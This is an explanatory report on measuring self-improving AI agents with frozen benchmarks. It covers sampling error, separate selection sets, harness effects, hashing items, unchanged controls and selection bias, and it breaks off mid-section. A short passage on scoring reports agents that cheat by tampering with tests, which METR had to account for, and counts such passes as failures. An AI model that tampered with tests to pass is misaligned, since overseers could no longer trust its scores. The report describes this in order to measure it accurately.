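# Frozen Benchmarks for Measuring Self-Improvement

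## What it means to measure a system's self-improvement

A self-improving AI system changes parts of itself, such as its weights, prompts, tools or code, and keeps the changes that appear to help. Most current examples are agents, programs in which a large language model works through a task in many steps, running commands and editing files. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a foundation model joined to a scaffold, which is the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. In that paper's account, self-improvement happens when the system itself obtains an update to the model or the scaffold and commits to it.

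Measuring self-improvement means finding out whether the later version of a system does better work than the earlier one, and by how much. This is harder than testing ordinary software because the process that changes the system usually acts on its test scores. A higher score may then mean that the system is more capable, or only that it is better suited to the tasks in the test.

In this report, a *version* is the complete system at the time of one measurement, including its model, prompts, tools, code and settings. V0 is the version at the first measurement, V1 the version at the second, and so on. Changing any component produces a different system for the purposes of measurement, even if the underlying model stays the same.

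### The improvement loop

Designs differ, but most follow a similar cycle. The current system attempts a set of tasks. The improvement process, which may be the system itself or a separate program, examines the results and proposes a change, such as a rewritten prompt, a new tool, a patch to the code, or another round of training. It then builds the changed system and scores it on a set of tasks. If the scores satisfy some rule, the changed system replaces the current one, a decision called *promotion*, and the next round starts with the promoted system. Many rounds can pass between two formal measurements, so V1 may differ from V0 by dozens of promoted changes.

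*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known system of this type. It starts from a single coding agent with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for editing files. In each iteration, an existing agent analyzes the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes one new feature and adds it to its own code. The foundation model inside the agent never changes. The new agent first attempts 10 tasks, which check that it can still edit a codebase. If it passes, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of repair tasks in real software repositories, the strongest agents go on to a total of 200 tasks. Unlike the simple cycle, the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of every agent that still runs and can still edit code, and the agents' scores influence which of them becomes the parent of the next agent. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved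 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent.

Other systems can change more of the improvement process itself. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) starts with a program that uses a language model to improve code, then repeatedly applies that program to itself. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that the system can also modify the mechanism that generates improvements.

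These designs aim at *recursive* self-improvement, in which the improvement process itself gets better. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed procedure can also keep producing better versions of a system, without any recursion. A benchmark of task performance cannot distinguish these two cases, but it can show whether the versions are getting better, which both cases require.

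### Items, scores and target tasks

An *item* is one task in a benchmark, together with its scoring rule. For a coding agent, an item might be a repository, a request to fix a bug and a set of tests, with a score of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. A version's benchmark score is its average score over all items.

People usually run a benchmark to learn about the *target distribution*, the whole range of tasks on which they claim improvement. The benchmark's items are a sample of that range. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats evaluation questions as draws from a larger population that nobody observes in full. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly distinguishes, in AI 800-3 (2026), between "benchmark accuracy" on the items in the benchmark and "generalized accuracy" on the broader population.

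*Sampling error* is the part of the gap between a version's benchmark score and the score it would get over the whole target distribution that comes from which items happened to be sampled. For n independent pass/fail items and a true success rate p, its typical size (the standard error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). If a version solves half of 400 items, its score has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 45% to 55%. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, notes that a 2-point gap between two models is often within the noise even on a benchmark of a few thousand items.

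Small test sets make the problem severe. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes self-improving agents with held-out sets of four to eight cases, where one case moves the score by 12 to 25 points. In one *RSIGym* (2026) experiment, a language model that was improving itself appeared to gain on a probe of six tasks, but the official comparison on the full task set showed no overall gain.

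The formula also assumes that the items played no part in producing the version under test. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a statistical treatment of when to accept an agent's changes, formally assumes that the evaluation set is independent of everything that shapes the search for improvements. In practice, this means keeping separate sets of tasks for separate purposes. *Development data* are the tasks and feedback that the improvement process may use freely. The *selection set* is the items whose scores decide which proposed changes are kept. An improvement process can overfit to a selection set without reading the tasks in it, because it keeps the changes that happened to score well there.

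*CoEvoBench* (2026), which tests how well language models improve other agent systems, divides its tasks into three sets. The models receive full execution details on the first set, only scores on a selection set, and nothing on a test set that the operator runs once at the end. In one run, the final candidate solved 42 of 51 selection tasks but only 22 of 51 test tasks. It still beat the reference system, which solved a third of the test tasks, so the gain was real but far smaller than the selection score suggested.

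A *frozen benchmark* is a set of items, scoring rules and running conditions that the evaluators fix before the first measurement and use for every version. In a *rolling benchmark*, they add, replace or retire items over time. A project may need both. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that write mathematical proofs for Lean, a program that checks them. The agents train on a benchmark whose difficulty changes as they evolve, so a score of 60% in one generation would not mean the same thing as 60% in a later one. The researchers therefore also ran selected agents on a fixed held-out test. The solve rate on that test rose from 12.7% for the first agent to 45.1% at generation 15.

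### An invented example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A team is developing a coding agent that improves itself by learning from its failures. Before the first measurement, the team freezes a benchmark of 400 programming tasks, each scored as pass or fail, and keeps it out of the improvement process, which has its own development data and selection set. The team then measures the agent every three months.

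| Version | Month | Tasks solved (of 400) | Share solved | Change from previous version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 0 | 200 | 50% | – |
| V1 | 3 | 224 | 56% | +24 tasks (6 points) |
| V2 | 6 | 232 | 58% | +8 tasks (2 points) |
| V3 | 9 | 256 | 64% | +24 tasks (6 points) |

### Three different claims

The team might conclude from this table that V3 is better than V0, that the agent improved at every step, or that the agent's improvement process works and would deliver similar gains if restarted. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) treats these as separate claims that each need their own evidence.

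To show that the last version beats the first, the team needs scores for V0 and V3 under the same conditions, on items that played no part in selection, with an estimate of the uncertainty in the difference. Chen and colleagues add that the final grader should not share the systematic errors of the judge that guided development. The invented example is in good shape here. Even if V0 and V3 had attempted two unrelated samples of 400 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 points, and the observed difference is 14. (They attempted the same tasks, which calls for a better calculation.)

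The Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on the same SWE-bench tasks that guided its search, so Chen and colleagues classify the rise as a headline result on the development signal. Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agent from that run on Polyglot, a coding benchmark in several programming languages that had no role in the run. It solved 28.9% of the tasks, against 14.2% for the starting agent. This smaller gain is better evidence of general improvement than the headline figure. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports the same type of check, with four external benchmarks that never affected which candidates survived.

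Showing that performance rose at each step requires scoring every version in the sequence, not just the first and last, on a fixed set of items outside the selection process. A rising development score is not enough. Chen and colleagues collect several cases where development scores and results on outside data diverged. In ECG-RSI, a system for reading electrocardiograms, the error rate on the feedback data fell from 39.63% to 21.33% over three rounds. Over the same rounds, the successive gains on seven external benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points to 3.01 to 0.38, and three of the seven benchmarks got worse in the last round. DataFoundry, which prepares training data, performed best after two rounds, and a third round lowered its finance score from 66.1 to 58.3.

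A sequence can dip and still end higher. In the lineage that led to the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent, scores fell below the parent's at iterations 4 and 56 but later surpassed those of all predecessors. In the invented example, all three steps go up, but the step from V1 to V2 is a gain of 8 tasks in 400. On the rough calculation above, that 2-point gain is smaller than its standard error, so the team should not yet claim improvement at every step.

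Testing whether the process would produce gains again requires repeating the whole run. The team would have to return to V0, rerun the loop, measure the result on held-out items, and report how much the results vary between runs. Testing V3 ten times with different random seeds would only show how consistently V3 performs. Chen and colleagues set the minimum at two independent runs, but caution that two runs can document a repetition without establishing that the gain is reliable. That caution seems warranted. MedForge-RSI is a system for detecting medical deepfakes, and its developers found that their best single-run result often failed to replicate with other seeds. The invented team has only one run, so it has no direct evidence of whether its process would produce gains again, however good V3 may be. The obvious obstacle is time, since a single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench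 takes about two weeks, and a nine-month program is even harder to repeat.

Some developers also claim that the improvement process itself has become better. The table cannot support that claim either, because the process and the agent changed together. Chen and colleagues ask for a separate experiment in which an earlier and a later improvement process start from the same system with the same budget. Of 26 studies that made the claim, 4 reported such a comparison.

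### How often studies report the evidence

Those 26 studies come from an October 2026 census by Chen and colleagues. They searched arXiv for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract, and found 173. They removed surveys, position papers, pure theory and other records without a working and evaluated improvement loop, which left 114 eligible studies. In 90 of these, the researchers describe their own system as recursively self-improving, and the census's main results concern this group.

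Of the 90 studies, 81 (90%) report some evaluation beyond the development tasks, including studies that only partly separate evaluation from development or do not explain the separation. Only 54 (60%) evaluate on tasks that nobody used for selection, including the choice of which checkpoint to report. Of the 27 studies that meet only the looser criterion, 14 also used their evaluation tasks for selection, 5 held out only part of the headline result, and 8 do not report whether the evaluation tasks were used for selection. Of the 45 studies that claim accumulating gains, 27 evaluate across rounds or checkpoints. Only 20 of the 90 (22%) report held-out results from two or more reruns of the full loop.

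The 60% figure is probably too high. An AI assistant first read each paper and proposed a value for every question in the codebook. A human then coded a random sample of 30 eligible studies without seeing the assistant's answers. The two disagreed 177 times, and a third reader, who did not know which answers were the human's, sided with the human in 174 of those cases. Chen and colleagues used the corrected codes for the sample and revised their rules for the remaining papers, but no human individually checked most of the codes for those papers.

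The sample gives a more trustworthy but much less precise estimate. It contains 22 studies that call their own system recursively self-improving. Of these, 45% evaluate on tasks that were not used for selection, and 14% report held-out results from at least two reruns. The gap remains under the stricter coding, but with only 22 papers, the exact percentages deserve little weight.

The census also covers only what researchers reported, which may be less than what they did, and the search misses work on similar systems under other names. As a partial check, Chen and colleagues coded 20 established works that another survey had chosen as representative, only two of which their own search had found. Nine of the 20 evaluated on tasks that had not been used for selection, and five reported held-out results from repeated runs.

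## Fixing the benchmark and the way it is run

Every claim about the invented coding agent depends on its four versions having taken the same test. If the system and the test both change between two measurements, the team cannot tell how much of the change in score came from each.

Let S(V, B) be the score of version V on benchmark B, where B includes the conditions under which the evaluators run the items. Suppose that the team measures V0 on B0 and, three months later, V1 on a revised benchmark B1. Then:

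S(V1, B1) − S(V0, B0) = [S(V1, B0) − S(V0, B0)] + [S(V1, B1) − S(V1, B0)]

The left bracket is the system's improvement on the old test, and the right bracket is the effect of changing the test. Both contain S(V1, B0), which the team never measured. A rise from 50% to 56% could therefore mean that the agent gained 6 points and the test stayed equally hard, or that the agent lost 4 points while the test became 10 points easier. Adding more items would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not separate the two effects.

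The team can keep the benchmark the same, so that B1 equals B0 and the right bracket is zero, or it can rerun V0 on B1 and compare the two versions there. A long project usually needs both, because evaluators can freeze the test items but rarely all the conditions under which they are run.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

Education researchers learned this in the 1980s. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests national samples of 9-, 13- and 17-year-olds to track what American students know. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) ran the assessment under a government contract. When ETS staff compared the 1986 reading results with those from 1984, they saw a substantial decrease among 9- and 17-year-olds and a slight improvement among 13-year-olds (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*). The 17-year-olds appeared to have lost about two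 years' worth of progress.

NAEP officials did not believe the drop in reading scores, because the 13-year-olds' reading scores and the scores in other subjects looked normal, and neither test publishers nor state assessment offices had seen a similar decline. The officials delayed their report on reading trends and looked for a cause. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that they considered the statistical procedures, the types of questions, and the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a day of testing, but none of these explained the drop.

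The designers had changed the test itself in several ways, each of which seemed minor at the time. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) lists a new definition of age eligibility, a single spring testing period in place of three points in the school year, and the inclusion of four subject areas. According to *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988), a panel of experts appointed by the Education Department found that students had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier than the 1984 test and had answered more background questions. The reading questions also appeared in a different order and among different material, which Zwick (1992) gives as part of the explanation for the drop.

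The first ETS inquiry ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. But Beaton and colleagues could not estimate the effect of the design changes from the existing data, because one group of students had taken the old test and a different group had taken the new one. ETS therefore gave both the 1984 and the 1986 tests to samples of students in 1988.

The resulting report, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990), attributed the large declines mainly to the different context in which the 1984 questions had appeared in 1986. A smaller change remained. Average proficiency fell slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and returned to its earlier level in 1988, according to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990). The researchers said they did not fully understand these results, and NAEP again left the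 1986 scores out of its trend report. The researchers' advice, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," has become a maxim.

Jeanne Chall, a Harvard reading researcher on the Education Department's panel, did not accept that the test was to blame. She argued that the declines were real and that a shift away from phonics had hurt weaker readers. The majority replied that curricula do not change fast enough to produce such a drop. They also suspected that the 1984 scores had been unusually high, because a temporary rise in the dropout rate may have removed weaker students from the 17-year-old sample. Better records of the test conditions would not have settled the dispute. The most direct check would have been to give the 1986 test to the students as they were in 1984, which was impossible. Evaluators can run the equivalent check on software if they keep a working copy of the first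 version.

### Where the system ends and the test begins

An AI agent takes a benchmark through a *harness*, the software that presents each task to the model and carries out the model's actions. The choice of harness can affect the score more than months of development. On September 3, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that humans can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for all providers, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats the lower score as the one for comparing models.

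The 37-point gap is more than twice the invented agent's gain over nine months. A team that used the Standard harness at month 0 and the Provider Adapter harness at month 3 could have reported a large improvement in a model that had not changed.

Better context management is a real improvement if the system made it. A benchmark that replaced the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code with a standard harness would miss everything that system had achieved. So before the first measurement, the team has to separate the version being tested from the running conditions. The version includes everything the improvement process is allowed to change. Everything else is part of the running conditions and must stay the same.

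*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) draws an unusually clear line between what an agent can change and what stays fixed. It tests how well language-model agents can improve a separate model by creating training data for it. The agent chooses the data and a few permitted training settings. The agent cannot submit its own training code or replace the base model, the optimizer, the software that serves the trained model, the test sandbox, the answer checker, or the scoring rule. Each main run has a nominal 16-hour limit and a $500 budget for the training service. For four of the six benchmarks, every agent faces the same fixed subset of 100 tasks.

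Of the searches that continued after reaching their best score, 78% ended with a lower-scoring attempt. Training and evaluation stayed the same, so Meng and colleagues can rule out a change in either as the cause. Chance is harder to rule out, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

### What to freeze and what to record

For the invented coding agent, the team could write down the following before month 0.

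| Component | Fixed before the first measurement | Recorded at every measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Task text, repositories and starting files | Hash of the item archive |
| Answers | Reference solutions and hidden tests | Hash, with a log of corrections |
| Grader | Grading code, or the exact version and prompt of a grading model | Grader version and verdict on every attempt |
| Agent software outside the version | Harness, operating system and libraries | Hash of the software image |
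| Tools | Available commands, internet access and outside services | Tool failures |
| Time and token budget | Limits per item and what happens when an attempt reaches them | Time and tokens used, and the share of attempts cut off |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and number of simultaneous requests | Settings sent and model identifier returned |
| Number of runs | Attempts per item and how they combine into a score | The result of every attempt |
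| Excluded runs | Conditions for repeating or excluding a run | Runs planned, completed, repeated and excluded |

The grader and the number of runs are easy to overlook. If a language model does the grading, an update to it can raise or lower every score, even when its name stays the same. The number of runs matters because there are several ways to combine them. An agent that solves an item 50% of the time in one attempt will solve it 75% of the time if the team counts the better of two independent attempts. Averaging the attempts avoids this, and the paired bootstrap can then be used to compute a confidence interval from the averages.

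A fixed token limit can lower a version's score simply because it writes longer answers. For one part of *Phantom Gains*, a study of self-improvement, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on solutions from a stronger one. The small model picked up the stronger model's wordy style, and the share of its answers cut off by the token limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. This made the most effective training method in the study look like the most destructive. A team can set a generous limit at the start and record how many attempts reach it, so that a lower score caused by cut-off answers is not mistaken for a loss of ability. It should not raise the limit later for the new version alone.

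The rule for excluding runs deserves as much care as the grader. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an automatic check meant to stop faulty software from being released. On one run, a database was not ready, so neither of the two tests for false alarms could run, and another part of the check completed only six of its eight tests. The program discarded the tests that had produced no result, counted violations among the rest, found none and passed the release. This went on for about two weeks. Jeon fixed it by adding a third outcome, "unable to determine", which counts as a failure, and by making the program compare the number of completed tests with the number expected.

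Dropping crashed runs can distort a benchmark score in the same way. Suppose 20 of V1's 400 runs crash, all on tasks it would have failed. If the team drops them, V1's score rises from 224 out of 400 (56.0%) to 224 out of 380 (58.9%), a larger increase than the agent made between months 3 and 6. Crashes also tend to be more common on long, difficult tasks, which give a program more time to fail. A safer rule is to repeat a run only when the logs show a fault outside the agent, allow the same number of repeats for every version, and count anything still unfinished as a failure. The person who applies the rule should not know whether the run was on track to pass.

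A model's result can also depend on how evaluators treat cheating. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates models' *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs for the task. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave three time horizons, each based on a different way of treating runs in which the model had cheated, and said it did not consider the figures robust.

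Even a small amount of cheating can matter. Suppose that V3 passed 256 of 400 tasks, but 12 of those passes came from tampering with the tests. Counting the 12 as passes gives 64.0%, counting them as failures gives 61.0%, and excluding them gives 244 out of 388, or 62.9%. For a claim about programming ability, counting them as failures makes the most sense, since the agent did not do the work. Excluding them would also mean scoring V3 and V0 on different sets of tasks. The team has to choose a rule before seeing which one favors the latest version.

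### Proving that the items did not change

The team can prove that its 400 items stayed the same without publishing them. It puts the items, answers, grading code and settings into a single archive and computes a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint of the file. The function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always produces the same hash, while changing one character in one test produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

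Before month 0, the team publishes the hash in a place where it cannot later edit the entry or its date. At month 9, the team gives the archive to an outside auditor, who computes the hash again and compares it with the published one. If they match, the archive has not changed since before the first measurement, because altering any item would have changed the hash. The team also could not have prepared an easier and a harder archive and decided later which one to reveal, because their hashes would differ.

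Hashing each item separately, and then hashing the list of item hashes, makes later corrections easier to check. If the team has to correct item 217, the auditor can confirm that the other 399 have not changed. With separate hashes, though, someone who suspects that a public task is in the benchmark can hash it and look for a match. To prevent this, the team adds a long random string to each item before hashing it and keeps the string secret until the audit.

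A matching hash is evidence only about a file's contents. It does not show that the team used the file in its measurements, that the tests inside are correct, or that nobody copied the items into the training data. The hash also covers nothing outside the archive, so if a test downloads the latest version of a library each time it runs, the test can change while the hash stays the same. The archive should include the libraries.

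The archive also has to work. In another of Jeon's cases, backup files opened correctly and matched their recorded hashes, but nobody could restore them. The team can guard against this by rebuilding the benchmark on a clean machine and running V0 on it before publishing the hash.

### Correcting errors and rescoring

The team will probably find some mistakes in the 400 programming tasks after month 0, as people have in well-known benchmarks. It should correct them, then rescore every version under the corrected rules.

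The work needed to correct a benchmark item depends on the mistake. If a test rejects correct solutions, the team can repair the test and regrade every version's saved solutions without rerunning any agent. If the task description was wrong, the saved solutions answer a different question, so each version has to attempt the corrected item. If an old version no longer runs, the team can remove the item from every version's score. In each case, the team should publish the new hash beside the old one, explain the change, and report the results before and after the change.

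Correcting only the latest scores would bias the comparison. Suppose eight faulty tests rejected correct solutions from V3, and four of them had also rejected correct solutions from V0. Regrading V3 alone raises its total from 256 to 264 tasks and makes its lead over V0 look like 16 points. Regrading both versions also raises V0 from 200 to 204, so the lead is 15 points.

How a team finds mistakes in the benchmark can also favor the newest version. Developers tend to study the failures of the system they are working on, so they will find tests that wrongly failed it but have less reason to look for tests that wrongly passed it or wrongly failed V0. Auditing randomly chosen items, including passes and failures from every version, avoids much of this problem.

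Errors in the analysis require the same treatment. In March 2026, the month it published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR made a correction that lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, although the models had not changed. Mixing estimates from before and after such a correction can hide real progress. If a 20% correction would reduce an old model's horizon from 300 minutes to 240, and a new model has a corrected horizon of 300 minutes, the new model's horizon is 25% longer. Comparing it with the old model's uncorrected figure would show no improvement.

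Evaluators sometimes have to change conditions that had nothing wrong with them, for example because a piece of software no longer receives security updates. NAEP faced this problem in 2004, when it updated its long-running trend test partly because of new rules on accommodations for students with disabilities. Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, explains that NAEP ran the old and new procedures in parallel that year. The results differed by only a few points, and NAEP reported both on the existing scale. An AI team can likewise run at least one stored version under both sets of conditions before it abandons the old ones.

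### The unchanged control

Careful records will not catch every change. A company that hosts a model may alter its hardware or software without telling customers, and a website that an agent uses may become slower. The team can look for such effects by using the stored V0 as an *unchanged control* and measuring it again at later time points, under the same conditions as the new versions. V0 itself has not changed, so any change in its score must come from the conditions or from chance.

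*Phantom Gains*, which Xu and colleagues published in August 2026, shows how large the chance component can be. They put the language model Qwen3-8B through three rounds of self-training. In each round, the model wrote solutions to math problems, and the researchers trained it on a filtered selection of them. One method kept solutions with the correct answer, and another kept solutions that matched the answer the model gave most often. The researchers also ran the same evaluation on a copy that had no self-training, to see how much it would appear to improve anyway.

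Some researchers track individual problems as well as average accuracy. If a model starts solving 20 problems and stops solving 15 others, its results have changed on 35 problems, but its total score rises by only 5. Some researchers count these gains and losses from a single answer per problem, using *greedy decoding*, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. In principle, this should give the same answer every time.

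Xu and colleagues evaluated the same untrained model twice on 200 problems. It solved 9 problems the first time that it failed the second time, and 6 the second time that it had failed the first time. Average accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, but someone who believed the model had been trained between the tests could have concluded that it forgot how to solve 1.5 problems for every one it learned to solve.

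The main cause was *request batching*. Servers process several requests together to save time, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This creates tiny rounding differences that can change which token comes first when two have nearly equal probabilities, and the rest of the answer may then change too. Xu and colleagues found that 16 of 200 verdicts changed between two evaluations with 64 requests in progress at once, but only 4 changed when they sent the requests one at a time. This is good evidence that batching caused most of the instability. The 4 remaining changes (2%) must have come from something the researchers could not control, possibly other customers' requests on the same servers.

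Xu and colleagues drew 128 answers per problem instead of relying on one, with some randomness in the sampling, and used the share of correct answers to estimate the model's ability on that problem. A problem that started as unsolved counted as solved only when this share reached about 59%, and a solved problem counted as lost only when it fell below about 41%. They placed each threshold two standard errors from 50%, so that ordinary variation would rarely carry a problem across both. For 128 answers, the standard error of a proportion is at most √(1/(4 × 128)), or 4.4 percentage points. On the 200 problems, the untrained model's apparent changes fell from 9 losses and 6 gains to 1 loss and no gains. On a set of 1,163 problems near the limit of its ability, the share that appeared to change fell from 18.9% to 0.8%.

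### Why one control measurement is not enough

A second measurement of V0 is also subject to chance, and a lucky result can make an unreliable method look sound. Xu and colleagues encountered this problem when they examined a statistic that other researchers use to detect new abilities. The statistic counts the problems that the trained model solves at least once but the original model never solved in a fixed number of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, the untrained copy of Qwen3-8B solved 7 of 25 competition problems that it had failed to solve in its first evaluation, which the statistic would count as new abilities.

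The cause is probability. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of solving a problem in any one attempt. Its chance of failing all 128 attempts is 0.995¹²⁸, or about 53%. If it fails them all in the first evaluation, the unchanged model has a 47% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next.

All seven apparent discoveries rested on a single correct answer out of 128. Requiring two correct answers would have removed all seven and reduced the false rate from 28% to zero, but that result came from only one comparison of the untrained model with itself. The study contained 11 separate evaluations of that model, because every training run began by measuring it. Taking each possible pair, with one evaluation as "before" and the other as "after", gave 110 comparisons. Across these, the stricter rule had an average false rate of 5.8%, and the worst pair reached 13.6%. Majority-vote training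 scored 4.8% under the same rule, which is no higher than the untrained model's average, although it would look like a small but real gain next to a control value of zero.

Xu and colleagues also checked how many control measurements they would have needed. With four, the estimated false rate could fall between 2.2% and 9.8%, depending on which four they used. They needed nine to get reliably within 2 percentage points of the full result. These numbers apply to one statistic, one model and one small set of problems, so nine is not a general requirement. But the study shows that two or three repetitions may be too few for claims about rare events.

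They eventually dropped the threshold. They pooled the 11 evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem, and tested whether the trained model's success rate on each problem was higher than this baseline could explain, correcting for the number of problems tested. To check the test, they held out each of the 11 evaluations in turn, treated it as a trained model, and found no false gains. On the 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, training on a stronger model's solutions produced 8 to 11 detectable improvements per run, while the self-training methods produced 0 to 2.

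The control did not account for every change. On the set of 1,163 problems, the model that trained on its own correct solutions lost 106 problems that it had solved at the start, even though its average accuracy rose by 5.6 points. Two measurements of the untrained model had shown 5 apparent losses, but the trained model had been measured four times. Xu and colleagues therefore arranged the untrained model's evaluations into sequences of four, and the typical number of losses was 8.

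Suppose that 8% of the invented team's verdicts change when V0 repeats the benchmark, as happened in the batching test with 64 simultaneous requests. That is 32 of 400 tasks. If each change is independent and equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the total will typically move by about √32, or 6 tasks, from one run to the next. The agent's 8-task gain between months 3 and 6 is only slightly larger. The team should measure the variation for itself, because a coding agent makes many decisions in a row and its results may vary more than those of a model answering math questions.

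The team probably does not need 128 attempts per task, which would mean 51,200 agent runs for each version. Xu and colleagues needed that many because they made claims about individual problems. An average over 400 tasks is much more stable, so a handful of full runs per version may be enough. The team should run V0 several times at month 0 to learn how much its score varies, then run it again alongside each new version. Interleaving the two versions' runs makes a temporary server problem likely to affect both.

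If V0 solved 200 tasks on average at month 0 but 212 at month 9, and its repeated runs rarely differed by that much, the conditions have probably become easier. V3's 256 tasks would then be a gain of 44 over V0 rather than 56, or 11 percentage points rather than 14. This comparison requires that V0 can still be run. A team that stores V0's weights, code and software image can run it again later, but if V0 relies on a commercial model that the provider withdraws, the team loses its control. Before the first measurement, the team should find out how long the provider will keep that exact model available.

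## Keeping the system's own failures and judgements out

Freezing a benchmark keeps the test the same for every version, but the test can still be unfair. The scores would exaggerate the improvement if the team chose its 400 tasks because V0 had failed them, or if the agent later practiced on them.

*Provenance isolation* means recording the source of every test item and training example so that nothing derived from one set reaches the other. The term is not established, but the method builds on familiar practices. Train–test separation keeps the examples used to train a model apart from those used to test it, usually by splitting a dataset once. Decontamination searches the training data for copies of test items and removes them. With a sealed test set, developers cannot see the items or answers before the evaluation.

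A self-improving system generates much of its own training data, often from its mistakes, so a test item can enter that data in a form that is no longer recognizable. The system can also influence the test, either when its failures determine which items are included or when its own judge determines which answers are right.

### Why an unchanged system improves on its past failures

Suppose the team starts with 1,000 candidate tasks and wants to keep only the difficult ones. It runs V0 once on each task and keeps the ones V0 fails. V0 has a 90% chance of passing each of the 500 easier tasks and a 30% chance of passing each of the 500 harder ones, so its true success rate across all 1,000 is 60%.

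The run produces about 400 failures, 50 on the easier tasks and 350 on the harder ones. V0 scores zero on these 400 tasks because the team selected only tasks that V0 had failed. If the team reruns V0 unchanged, V0 will pass about 45 of the 50 easier tasks and 105 of the 350 harder ones, which is 150 out of 400, or 37.5%. A team that used zero as its baseline would report a gain of 37.5 points for an agent that had not changed.

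Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. A task with pass probability p enters the set with probability 1 − p and then passes the second run with probability p. The expected score on the second run is therefore

E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

where E is the average over all the candidate tasks. In the example, this is 0.15/0.40. The false gain disappears only if V0 always fails the tasks that it can fail at all, and agents are rarely that consistent. Mitra and Saluja (2026), in *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights*, cite results from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, in which 33–55% of task verdicts changed across four identical trials.

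Requiring several failures helps only partly. If the team keeps only the tasks that V0 failed four times in a row, almost all the easier tasks drop out and about 120 of the harder ones remain. V0, unchanged, still passes 30% of those on its fifth attempt.

The team could instead discard the zero and rerun V0 on the selected tasks, which gives an accurate baseline of 37.5%. But the selection would still distort the comparison. Suppose V1 has a 60% chance of passing each of the 1,000 tasks. Overall it is no better than V0, since it has gained 30 points on the harder tasks and lost 30 on the easier ones. On the 400 selected tasks, however, it scores 60% and appears 22.5 points better, because the selection left out most of the tasks on which it got worse.

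### Flawed items among the failures

Some benchmark items have wrong reference answers or tests that reject correct solutions. A capable system fails these items and passes most of the others, so the faulty items make up a much larger share of its failures than of the benchmark.

Suppose that 2% of 1,000 items have wrong answers in the key, and that the system always fails them. If it passes 90% of the sound items, it fails 98 sound items and 20 flawed ones, so flawed items make up about 17% of its failures. That share grows as the system improves. If it passes 98% of the sound items, it fails only about 20 of them, and flawed items make up half of its failures. A later version can pass the flawed items only by reproducing the mistakes in the answer key.

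In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked 308 answers that six physics benchmarks had scored as wrong. Flawed questions or reference answers caused 194 of these apparent errors, and graders that rejected correct answers caused another 95. In one case, the grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Only 19 of the 308, or 6%, were real errors by the model, so a test made from all 308 cases would have measured very little of the model's ability in physics.

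On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists checked only questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. The study therefore cannot show how much more common flaws are among failures than among passes. The selection may also have favored GPT-5.6 Sol. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, GPT-5.6 Sol initially scored 47.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 47.0%. After the physicists removed 86 flawed questions, all of which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, the scores rose to 78.7% and 75.7%. Some of the wider gap could have arisen because nobody searched for flawed questions that only Fable 5 had failed.

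### Tests that target one model

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) provides the best direct evidence on whether such selection disadvantages the targeted model. The researchers filtered four English-language datasets using AFLite, an algorithm that trains many simple classifiers on a language model's internal representations and removes the test items they usually get right. They did this with each of 18 models in turn, then tested all 18 on the remaining items.

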